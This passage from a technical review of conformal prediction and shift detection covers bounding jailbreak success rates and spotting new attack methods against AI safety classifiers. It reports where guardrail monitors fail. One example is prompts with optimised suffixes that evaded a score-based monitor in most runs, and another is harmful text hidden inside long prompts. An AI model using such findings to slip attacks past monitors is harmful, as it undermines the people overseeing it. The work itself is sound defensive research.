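The weights greatly improved coverage for DeBERTa on paraphrases but did little for the other three classifiers. The embeddings contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, enough for the simple classifier to separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so the weights all fell to the minimum of 0.1, and equal weights don't correct for differences between old and new prompts.

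Even the small gains for these three classifiers probably come from the weight Leong gave the new prompt, not from a partial correction. Leong always set this weight to 1, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues would have used the prompt's likelihood ratio. With 300 old prompts weighted at 0.1 each, the total weight is 31, and the threshold has to cover 0.9 × 31 = 27.9 of the old prompts' 30 units of weight. This raises the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the old scores to the 93rd, regardless of what the new prompts look like.

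A developer could easily miss this failure because a high effective sample size is usually reassuring, and here it stayed at about 300 out of 300, the maximum. It was that high because the weights had become nearly equal across prompts. For DeBERTa, coverage improved by 39 points when the effective sample size was 46, by 16 points when it was 88 and by only 2 points when it was 206. Checking directly how many weights have reached the limit would be safer.

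Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69.0% seems to be ShieldGemma's coverage without any weights. Its coverage with the collapsed weights was already 76.5%, so the reduction itself probably added about 13 of the 20.5 points. Leong didn't measure coverage with 32 dimensions on the paraphrases or the suffixes.

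The result also depends on using 32 dimensions. With 64, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. At 32, Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, so a few prompts could change the result. A developer without labelled examples of the new attacks would struggle to tell which number of dimensions gave the right coverage.

Part of the collapse comes from having more dimensions than examples. Leong randomly split one set of harmless prompts into "old" and "new" groups and trained the separating classifier on Text-Moderation's embeddings. The classifier was 94% accurate on its training prompts but close to guessing on others (an AUC of 0.53). Because the split was random, there was no shift to correct, yet 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Testing the separating classifier on prompts it hasn't seen would reveal this kind of error.

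Much of the rest may be explained by a real lack of overlap between the two groups of prompts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so the new kind of prompt could not appear in the calibration set. A classifier that separates the two groups perfectly is then correct, and the right response is to admit that the old data can't support a prediction. Using fewer dimensions made the groups look more alike, but they still didn't overlap.

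Some of the higher coverage might come from prediction sets that contain both labels. Such sets always cover the correct label but are useless for screening prompts. Leong didn't measure how often they occurred, so they could account for part of the 33-point gain. They could also have raised DeBERTa's coverage on the jailbreak collections, which at 98.5% is well above the 90% target.

### Coverage from a single calibration set

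Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee is only for average coverage across all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, and each developer has just one. With 99 calibration attacks, a 90% target and no shift, coverage varies between developers with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one might get 93% and another 87%. Large calibration sets reduce this variation, but about half of developers still get less than the target, as Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

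Weighting usually increases this variation in coverage. In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) describe the effect as a loss of reliability from the smaller effective sample. In Tibshirani and colleagues' wing-section test, coverage varied about as much with weights as it did with an unweighted calibration set of the effective size.

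A developer can compensate by aiming for higher coverage than they need. Pournaderi's September paper gives a formula for how much higher, based on the likelihood ratios, the size of the calibration set and the confidence required. In the earlier example of a shift from 10% to 50% role-play, a developer with 1,000 calibration attacks and known weights should aim for 95.4% coverage to be 95% confident that their own error rate is at most 10%. Without the shift, the formula gives 92.4%.

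The new bound improves on earlier ones mainly when a few inputs have very large likelihood ratios. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one, so its ratio is about 21. Earlier bounds used the largest ratio, which in effect made the calibration set 21 times smaller. The new bound depends mostly on the average ratio among the 5% of new cases with the highest ratios, which is 5.2.

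This is good for overall coverage, but coverage is an average, so the predictions could still be wrong for every member of such a small subgroup. A developer worried about one dangerous family would need a separate guarantee for it, which requires enough calibration attacks from that family.

When the weights are very uneven, collecting more data can reduce the error in coverage more slowly. Normally, quadrupling the number of calibration attacks halves the typical error. Pournaderi's November paper proves that this rate holds only if the average likelihood ratio in new traffic is finite, as it is in the role-play example, where it equals 2.78. When the average is infinite because some inputs have enormous ratios, halving the error can take about eight times as much data, or more.

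### The cost of estimated weights

All these calculations assume that the weights are correct. Estimating the weights adds a further error that more calibration data can't remove. Suppose the developer believes that half of new attacks are role-play when the true share is 70%. The weighted estimate will approach 10.5% as they test more old attacks, but the true failure rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%.

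Pournaderi's September paper adds a term for this error to the bound on miscoverage. The term is the largest gap between the true distribution of scores in new traffic and the distribution that the estimated weights imply. A developer can't determine its size from the calibration data, because the same data are compatible with many kinds of new traffic. Some mistakes in the weights are harmless, though. For example, overestimating how many attacks are in French won't change the coverage if language has no effect on the scores.

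Estimated weights can even give slightly more precise results than true ones. By chance, a calibration set might contain 12% role-play when the population it came from has 10%. Unlike weights based on the true 10%, weights based on the actual count correct for this difference. In the role-play example, using the actual counts reduces the standard error from about 2.07 to 2.01 percentage points. Pournaderi's November paper proves that similar gains are possible for coverage when developers fit the weights using the calibration inputs. But this reduces only random error, and the estimated ratio could still be badly wrong.

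Developers can partly check the weights by judging a small sample of new attacks. If the covariate-shift assumption and the weights are both right, the weighted scores from the calibration set should have the same distribution as the scores in the new sample. Pournaderi gives a statistical test for a difference between the two distributions. A clear mismatch shows that the assumption, the weights or both are wrong, but a match doesn't prove that both are right. The failure chance could have risen for some inputs and fallen for others without changing the overall distribution of scores, and a small sample could easily miss a rare new family of attacks.

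### Kernel mean matching

A developer can also choose the weights without estimating a likelihood ratio for each input. In kernel mean matching, a method from the 2000s, the developer looks for weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average across many features. The weights have an upper limit, so a single old case can't dominate. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun combined this method with conformal prediction in *KMM-CP* (March 2026).

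They prove a bound on how far coverage can be from its target. Apart from a small approximation error, the bound has two parts, one that grows with the remaining mismatch between old and new inputs and one that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The bound explains the tradeoff in the method, but it is too loose to serve as a practical guarantee. With an effective sample size of 360 and 95% confidence, the second part alone allows an error of 33 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points would take an effective sample size of about 15,500.

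The researchers also propose a selective version for cases with poor overlap, which makes predictions only for new inputs that have close counterparts in the calibration set. They tested both versions on five datasets of molecular properties, such as toxicity, using the molecules furthest from the average as the new data. The selective version kept half of these molecules. The table shows the average gap between target and actual coverage across the five datasets.

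| Method | Average gap in coverage |
|---|---|
| No weights | 24.4 points |
| Weights from a simple classifier | 17.8 points |
| Weights from estimated densities (best version) | 14.0 points |
| Kernel mean matching | 11.3 points |
| Selective kernel mean matching | 6.3 points |

The gap for the selective version is 55% smaller than for the best density-based weights, but about two thirds of that improvement came from dropping half of the molecules and the rest from the matching. The selective version was still off by 21 points on one dataset about whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Laghuvarapu and colleagues say the method still needs testing in other domains.

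The inputs that this method drops would often be the new jailbreak attacks. In the earlier example with an unseen family, a perfect version would set aside the unfamiliar tenth of traffic and correctly report a failure rate of 10.5% for the rest, but the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 9.45% to 19.45%. Setting those prompts aside would reduce risk only if the developer acted on the selection, for instance by blocking them or sending them to a human reviewer. If the system answered them anyway, the developer would need a bound that holds without a likelihood ratio, or tests of the new attack.

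## Guarantees for shifts that are not known in advance

Weighted conformal prediction only works if the developer can estimate how the mix of attacks has changed. Other methods don't need this estimate. Some set a margin wide enough for a range of possible changes. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the margin as results come in, and audited conformal prediction uses a small labelled sample of new cases. There seems to be no published test of any of these methods on whether jailbreaks succeed, so a developer has to judge them by their assumptions and by results on other kinds of data.

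### Covering every mixture of known families

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, start with labelled data from several sources, which for jailbreaks would be attack families. The developer doesn't need to know the new mix of families, or which family a new attack belongs to. For each family k and each possible outcome y of the new attack, they compute a p-value:

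p_k(y) = (1 + number of calibration attacks in family k at least as unusual as the new attack with outcome y) / (n_k + 1),

where n_k is the number of calibration attacks in the family. The prediction set includes y if the p-value is at least α for any one family.

In the earlier example, a judge rates answers from 0 to 10 and the developer adds a margin to a guessed rating. If the margins needed for 90% coverage are 1 point for plain requests, 4 for role-play and 6 for ciphers, the method uses 6 for every attack. This is at least as large as the margin each family needs, so coverage is at least 90% for each family and for any mixture of the three.

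A mixture's failure rate likewise can't exceed that of its worst family, which was 20% in the earlier table of plain requests and role-play. That figure comes from only 100 attacks, and allowing for sampling error raises the bound to about 28%. The weighted estimate for an even mixture was 10.5%, so not knowing the mixture makes the answer much less precise.

At a 90% target, if even one family has fewer than nine calibration attacks, its prediction set includes every rating, which makes the combined prediction useless.

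Yang and Jin reduce the width by learning a single score that takes all the sources into account. In simulations with three sources, this made prediction sets about 34% smaller in a classification task and about 22% narrower in a regression task than combining the separate sets did. They also tested the method on satellite images from six regions, wealth estimates for urban and rural areas, and medical records. On the wealth data, calibrating on only one type of area gave coverage as low as about 60%, while the new method stayed close to its 90% target.

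The guarantee covers only mixtures of known attack families, so it doesn't cover a new family. If a tenth of attacks come from a new family and their ratings always exceed the predicted limit, coverage could fall from 90% to 0.9 × 90% = 81%.

The guarantee can also fail when attackers change methods within a family. In the earlier example, switching to the stronger role-play template raised the overall failure rate to 40.5%, above the 28% bound. Treating each template as its own source would restore the guarantee, but the highest measured rate would then be 80%.

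*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies similar p-values to jailbreaks, but uses them to detect when attacks come from an unseen method, not to bound how often that method succeeds.

### Covering every distribution within a chosen distance

A developer can also try to cover every distribution that is close enough to the calibration data. Closeness can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage falls by no more than this distance. To keep 90% coverage after a shift of up to 5%, the developer can use the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th. A shift of up to 10% would require the 100th percentile, so the prediction would have to include every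 outcome.

Attackers can easily exceed this limit just by changing how often they use existing attacks. In the previous section, an increase in role-play from 10% to 50% of attacks raised the error rate of an uncorrected prediction from 10% to 30%, so the total variation distance between the old and new scores is at least 20%. A bound that allows for a shift this large excludes nothing, even though both attack families were in the calibration set and known weights would have corrected the error.

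*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses other measures of distance, called f-divergences, which average a function f of the likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², for example, the increase in role-play has a divergence of about 0.89. To cover every shift of that size, the developer would need the 99.5th percentile of the old scores. That margin is finite, but estimating it takes at least about 200 calibration attacks.

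However, the f-divergences that Cauchois and colleagues use are infinite if the new data include anything that had no chance of appearing in the old data. If we measure the divergence between distributions of prompts, even a tiny share of attacks from a wholly new family puts the new distribution outside the set, whatever radius the developer chose.

Measuring the distance between scores is less restrictive, because a new kind of attack may still get scores similar to those of earlier attacks. Suppose a new cipher and an old role-play template both get ratings about 3 points higher than predicted. The guarantee could still hold because their scores are similar, even though their prompts don't overlap. The developer can't check this until they have judged some answers to the new attack.

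The developer also has to choose the radius before seeing the shift. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate a plausible radius, but describe the method as heuristic. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several such bounds on images with increasingly severe corruption. The bounds kept coverage higher than ordinary conformal prediction did, but a fixed allowance for shift eventually became too small, and a larger one made the prediction sets bigger.

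The closest test involving attackers comes from network security. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applied a total variation bound to classifiers that detect malicious traffic. The bound was nontrivial only for attacks that directly queried the classifier's score.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, try to use unlabelled new data to estimate the loss of coverage, so the developer doesn't have to specify the type of shift in advance. But for a new attack family, any such estimate would still depend on an assumption linking that family to the old ones.

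### Adjusting the margin after each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method predicts one outcome at a time, finds out whether the prediction set contained it, and adjusts the next set. If α is the target error rate and α_t is the level used in round t, the update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

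where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The margin in round t is the (1 − α_t) quantile of earlier scores, so a lower level means a wider prediction.

With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.009 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.001. Nine correct predictions therefore cancel out one error, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds

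|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the level starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.91/10 = 0.091 after 1,000 rounds, so the bound allows an average error of up to 0.191. After 10,000 rounds it allows about 0.109.

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. When the level falls below 0, the prediction set includes every possible outcome, so the method can't make an error and the level rises. When the level goes above 1, the set is empty, which always counts as an error, so the level falls. Because this keeps the level within a fixed range, the number of errors can't exceed its target by much.

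This argument limits excess errors more tightly than the two-sided bound does. The level can fall by at most 0.11, from 0.1 to −0.01, which allows at most 0.11/0.01 = 11 errors above the target. The average error is therefore at most 11.1% over 1,000 rounds and 10.11% over 10,000.

Those errors can still all fall in one wave of attacks. The method could make 890 correct predictions and then 110 errors in a row, for an average error rate of 11%. During the 890 correct rounds, the level would rise from 0.1 to 0.99, so the margin would be very small just before the wave arrived. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only on average over the stream.

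The method can also reach its target error rate without making useful predictions. Suppose the level is 0.1 when a new wave begins, every score in the wave is higher than any seen before, and the developer doesn't add the new scores to the calibration set. The method makes 12 errors in a row, which pushes the level below zero. The method then includes every possible outcome in its predictions for several rounds until the level is positive again, makes another error, and repeats the cycle. About nine in ten predictions include every outcome and the rest are wrong, so the error rate is the intended 10%.

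Some of this instability comes from the constant step size. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that in a closely related method, which adjusts the score threshold directly, a constant step makes coverage swing between extremes forever, even when the data never shift. If the steps shrink over time, the threshold can settle, but it also responds more slowly to a new attack. If the step starts at 1 rating point and shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.6), it is about 0.004 points after 10,000 rounds. Raising the threshold by 3 points would then take more than 800 errors, compared with 34 at a constant step of 0.1.

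Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005. They show results for four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis with the fixed level but stayed close to the target with the adaptive method. The adaptive method performed well on all twelve stocks.

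This method suits stock prices because the correct answer arrives the next day without anyone having to label it. A developer has to judge whether a jailbreak worked, and Leong notes that labels for safety classifiers usually don't arrive in real time. If each label arrived 500 attacks late, the method could make about 500 further errors in a sudden wave before it reacted. Labelling a random one in twenty attacks would save work, but it would then take about 240 attacks to collect the 12 labelled errors needed to push the level below zero.

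The labels also have to be correct, because the method controls the error rate calculated from the judge's labels. Suppose the developer predicts that attacks will fail, so each harmful answer is an error, and the judge recognises only 65% of these answers, as the best chat model in Gao's test did. If the judge never flags a harmless answer, a reported error rate of 10% means a true rate of about 15%.

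Even with perfect labels, a 10% error rate in the predictions doesn't mean that attacks succeed 10% of the time. If every prediction includes both success and failure as possible outcomes, the error rate is zero however often attacks succeed.

### Learning from a small sample of new cases

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has an old classifier and a small labelled sample from the new population. For jailbreaks, the classifier might predict whether an attack will succeed, and the sample would be recent attacks with judged outcomes.

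The method randomly splits the new sample in half. It trains an audit model on the first half to predict whether the old classifier will be right about a given case. The audit model can use the input, its distance from the original training data and the old classifier's confidence. The method uses the second half to calibrate prediction sets in one of two ways.

The simpler version uses the audit model to correct the old classifier's probabilities, then applies ordinary conformal prediction. For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes and the old classifier predicts failure. If the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this prediction is right, the corrected probabilities are 70% for failure and 30% for success. This version guarantees the target coverage on average over the new population.

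The other version groups cases by how reliable the audit model expects the old classifier to be, and guarantees coverage in each group. But the audit model may put cases in the wrong group. Coverage for the cases that are truly hard is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases that are truly hard).

If 10% of cases are hard and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guarantee for hard cases falls from 90% to 68%.

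"Unknown shift" here means the developer doesn't need to know how the new population differs from the old one, but they still need labelled cases from the new population. Future cases also have to be exchangeable with those labelled cases. If attackers change methods again after the developer collects them, the guarantee no longer applies.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with five possible labels, where a tenth of the new cases had shifted in a way that made their labels harder to predict. The table shows coverage for hard cases, on which the old classifier had at most a 50% chance of being right. Brackets show the average number of labels in the prediction set. The target was 90% coverage over all cases.

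| New labelled cases | Ordinary conformal prediction | Audited, overall guarantee | Audited, group guarantees | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% (1.4) | 67% (3.1) | 74% (3.4) | 81% (3.8) |
| 1,000 | 45% (1.4) | 84% (3.9) | 90% (4.3) | 68% (2.6) |
| 5,000 | 46% (1.4) | 87% (4.0) | 91% (4.4) | 73% (2.7) |

Ordinary conformal prediction used the same new data and reached about 90% coverage overall, but it covered 99% of the easy cases and fewer than half of the hard ones. Auditing greatly improved coverage of the hard cases, mostly by giving them much larger prediction sets. With 1,000 labelled cases, the version with group guarantees listed an average of 4.3 of the five labels for a hard case. A random choice of that many labels would include the right one about 86% of the time, so the sets contained little information beyond a warning that the case was hard.

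That warning could still be useful, since the same version listed only 1.4 labels for an easy case. But for a jailbreak prediction with two outcomes, the only larger set is "success or failure". Zhou and colleagues tested one task with two outcomes, detecting tumours in images, a tenth of which came from a different hospital. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, auditing again improved coverage of the cases on which the old classifier was unreliable. They found similar results on photographs when a tenth had altered contrast.

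Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is that a good audit model is hard to train on very little data. A new jailbreak family could make this worse. If the family accounts for a tenth of attacks, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 examples of it, and splitting the sample in half leaves about ten for training and ten for calibration.

### The first day of a new attack

The methods need different kinds of labels, but none can estimate how well a new attack works until someone has judged some of the model's answers to it.

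| Method | Labels needed | Width of the prediction | First day of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of known families | Old attacks from every family | As wide as the worst known family requires | The guarantee doesn't cover the new family |
| Distance from old data | Old attacks, plus a guess at the largest shift | Grows with the allowed shift and may include everything | The guarantee holds only if the shift is within the allowance |
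| Adaptive conformal inference | Prompt results for new attacks | Can be narrow in calm periods and include everything in a wave | Errors continue until labels arrive |
| Audited conformal prediction | A sample of new attacks, probably several hundred | Narrow for easy cases and wide for hard ones | The guarantee doesn't apply until the developer has a new sample |

Suppose a developer sees 1,000 attacks in a day, and 100 come from a new family whose ratings exceed any finite limit the developer would predict. A method with exactly 90% coverage on the other 900 attacks makes about 90 errors on those and 100 on the new family, or 190 in total. This could happen with the method for mixtures, or with audited conformal prediction calibrated on an earlier sample. A total variation bound that allows for a 5% shift makes about 45 errors on the 900 attacks and 100 on the new family, or 145 in total.

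Adaptive conformal inference also makes about 190 errors if the labels arrive the next day. With immediate labels, a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, it makes at most 111, but only by widening its predictions for all attacks, including the 900 from familiar families.

When the mix of known families changes, the mixture method seems the best of these options, because it needs no new labels and its main assumption is fairly easy to understand. When a new family appears, most of the benefit comes from the new labels, and a simpler calculation may be enough. For example, if the developer judges a random sample of 200 of the day's attacks and finds 20 successes, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the overall success rate. This requires no likelihood ratio, radius or audit model, but the bound holds only until the attacks change again, which could be very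 soon if attackers react to the defence.

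## Detecting that a new attack method has arrived

Attackers won't tell the developer when they change their methods, and judging answers continuously takes a lot of work. A developer might therefore watch something easier to measure, such as the score a guardrail gives each prompt, and collect new labels when the scores start to change. Statisticians call this shift detection.

### From reference sample to alarm

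The developer saves a reference sample of scores from a period when they trusted the old risk estimate. The monitor then keeps a sliding window of the latest scores, perhaps 100, and calculates a test statistic that measures how much the window differs from the reference. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm raised when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and the delay is the number of prompts between a real change and the alarm.

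One common statistic comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which dates from the 1930s. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = largest value, over all scores x, of |share of window at or below x − share of reference at or below x|.

Suppose a guardrail scores every ordinary prompt below 0.2 and every prompt from a new attack above 0.8. Once the window holds 30 attack prompts and 70 ordinary ones, 70% of its scores are below 0.2, compared with 100% of the reference scores, so D is 0.3. In one of Leong's experiments, the threshold for a window of 100 was 0.292, so the alarm would go off at the 30th attack prompt. If the attack's scores overlap those of ordinary prompts, D grows more slowly and the alarm comes later. If the attack makes up only a tenth of traffic, D will stay around 0.1 and may never reach the threshold.

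A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays. Chance fluctuations shrink roughly with the square root of the window's length, so a window of 200 scores could use a threshold of about 0.21. The monitor could then detect an attack that makes up a quarter of traffic, but it would take 42 prompts instead of 30 to detect a sudden, complete change.

### Why repeated checking needs its own guarantee

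A test with a 5% false alarm rate is fine if the developer runs it once, but over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The chance is lower for sliding windows, because they overlap and their results are correlated, but it still rises for as long as the monitor runs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that correcting for this with a stricter threshold that treats the checks as separate tests is too cautious, because it ignores the correlation.

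Another option is to set the threshold by simulation. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest D in each, and used the 97th percentile. This accounts for the overlap, but only for streams of about the same length. In one experiment by Qian and colleagues, a detector with a fixed threshold gave no false alarms over 40 prompts, but gave them in 3.5% of streams of 200 and 14.8% of streams of 1,000.

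Betting tests can give a guarantee that holds however long the monitor runs. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the traffic has changed. Each new score gets a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of reference scores at least as extreme as the new one. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by

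1 + (0.5 − p),

which is 1.5 when p is near 0 and 0.5 when p is near 1. The average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to get richer while the traffic stays the same. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler has 20 units. If every prompt from a new attack has a p-value near 0, this takes eight prompts, since 1.5^8 is about 26.

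The standard version of this test ranks each score among all the scores so far, including those that arrived after the change. As prompts from a new attack accumulate, they begin to look normal and the evidence weakens. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a version that keeps the reference sample fixed. A fixed sample has its own quirks, and a gambler could profit from them even if nothing had changed, so each bet also pays a tax to cover the sampling error. A simple choice for the size of this error is

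√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the chance that the true error is larger. With 500 scores and a δ of 5%, it is about 0.06, so the gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that. With 100 scores the figure is 0.14, and the monitor would miss more of the subtle changes.

The tax also makes late changes harder to detect. A gambler who keeps betting during a long quiet period loses money and has to win it back after the change. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier method's median delay became about nine times as long when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. They divide the money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so one starts just after the change and has lost nothing. Their method detected late changes two to five times as fast as earlier betting tests.

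Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever giving a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, the detection delay has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the quiet period. This required growth is fairly slow, since the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand. A developer who runs a monitor for years might instead accept a weaker guarantee on the average time until a false alarm, known as the average run length, because one false alarm every six months could be tolerable.

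The guarantee may also slow detection somewhat. When Leong gave a KS monitor and a betting test the same reference scores on 120 streams, the mean delay was 27.5 prompts for the KS monitor and 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test's guarantee wasn't exact, because it requires the true mean of the reference distribution, which Leong had to estimate from 500 scores. In simulations, estimating the mean raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

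### A change in traffic and a rise in risk

These monitors detect changes in the prompts, but the developer wants to know whether the failure rate has risen. A new cipher that the model always refuses could set off an alarm even though it lowers the overall failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a good monitor should ignore such harmless shifts because unnecessary alarms are expensive.

Risk can also rise without triggering an alarm. Leong tested a monitor that tracked the scores of a safety classifier, using 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make that classifier score them as harmless. The monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored about 0.01, like ordinary prompts. A guardrail's own scores may therefore be worst at revealing the attacks that do it the most damage. The test was small, however, and four of the prompts had lost their suffixes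 when long prompts were cut to a fixed length.

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid both problems by monitoring the failure rate itself. They calculate an upper bound on the rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average rate since deployment began, and raise an alarm when

lower bound on the rate in use > upper bound on the tested rate + tolerance.

The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every attack. The test works for any kind of change, as long as the developer can get labels for some of the cases.

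However, an average since the start of deployment responds slowly after a long quiet period. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, and the developer wants an alarm when the average exceeds 5%. Even with perfect knowledge of the rates, the alarm takes 200 further attacks if the change comes after 1,000 attacks, and 2,000 if it comes after 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step to detect the change sooner, although this usually means accepting a weaker guarantee, on the average run length (the average time until a false alarm). *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the rise in risk.

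The main cost of monitoring risk is labelling. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce it by combining many labels from a model with a few from people. In its simplest form, their estimate is

judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (people's rate on labelled answers − judge's rate on the same answers).

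For example, suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers. People check a separate random sample of 200 and find that 8% are harmful, while the judge flags only 5% of that sample. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the original 6% gives an estimate of 9%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the bounds wider. The method would be useful for jailbreaks because judges' error rates seem to change a lot between attacks. However, people need to label new answers in every round, because a correction from old attacks may be wrong for a new one.

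*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones. It reports good control of false alarms on real datasets, even with imperfect error predictions. But Zhang and colleagues object that methods without labels need hard-to-check assumptions about the model. The error predictor would not have been trained on a new jailbreak, and earlier tests found that such predictors often do badly on attacks left out of training.

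A monitor can also help diagnose what has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs one betting test on the inputs alone and another on the inputs and outcomes together. When the first test detects a shift in the inputs, the second starts reweighting the old data, as in weighted conformal prediction. If reweighting corrects for the shift, the model doesn't need retraining. If the second test still raises an alarm, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If it raises an alarm when the inputs seem unchanged, the same inputs are probably producing different outcomes. For jailbreaks, these three cases correspond roughly to a new mix of known attack families, a new family, and a change in the model or judge. Prinster and colleagues didn't test the method on jailbreaks, and it needs outcome labels.

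### How quickly alarms go off

In a June 2026 study, Leong tested alarms for safety classifiers across 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window lengths. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. A KS monitor tracked the classifier's scores, and Leong also ran it on a matching stream without a shift.

Leong counted a detection only if the shifted stream set off an alarm after the shift and the matching stream set off none. Of the 800 combinations, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. Every shifted stream set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms. In 68 combinations the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the matching stream set off an alarm; seven combinations had both problems. The false-alarm rate on the matching streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers.

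The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table shows the mean delay over both windows for each classifier and kind of shift.

| Classifier | Jailbreak collections | Paraphrases | Mixed-language prompts | Long texts | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 23.5 | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 24.8 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 25.3 |
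| Llama Guard 3 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27.6 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.7 |

No classifier was fastest for every shift. DeBERTa took longest to detect the suffixes, which were the easiest shift for Llama Guard. So a developer who measures the delay on one kind of attack can't assume it will be similar for another.

The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, which limits what these results show about new jailbreaks. A classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones will produce very different scores for the two groups, even if every attack uses a familiar method. The study therefore shows that monitors can quickly detect a flood of harmful prompts, but not that they can distinguish a new attack method from an old one. Leong also cautions that the study doesn't measure loss of accuracy.

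The monitor can raise an alarm without any sign of higher risk, as it did with the long texts. Leong hid harmful passages inside long harmless ones, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 texts contained nothing harmful when the classifier scored them. The monitor still detected this shift about as quickly as most of the others.

In the main experiment, every prompt after the shift came from the new source, but a new attack will usually start as a small share of traffic. Leong simulated this using DeBERTa's typical scores for paraphrases. The KS monitor detected the new prompts at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM detector, which keeps a running total of small deviations, reached that detection rate at 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. Only about 37 of those would be new attacks, so the detector needs a similar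 amount of evidence, but that evidence takes much longer to arrive.

Changes in ordinary traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong switched from a uniform set of harmless prompts to a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, so its advantage at low shares may not hold in practice.

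### Recognising an unfamiliar attack method

In their October 2026 paper, Qian and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether all the attacks in a stream come from one known method. A switch from one known method to another shouldn't set off an alarm. Their detector, Persist-3, works in four steps.

1. For each new prompt, it takes the target model's internal activations and measures how far they are from the average for each known method. It converts each distance to a conformal p-value, using that method's calibration prompts.
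2. For each known method, it averages −ln(p) over the last ten prompts. This is the evidence against that method. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0.7 and a p-value of 0.05 contributes 3.0.
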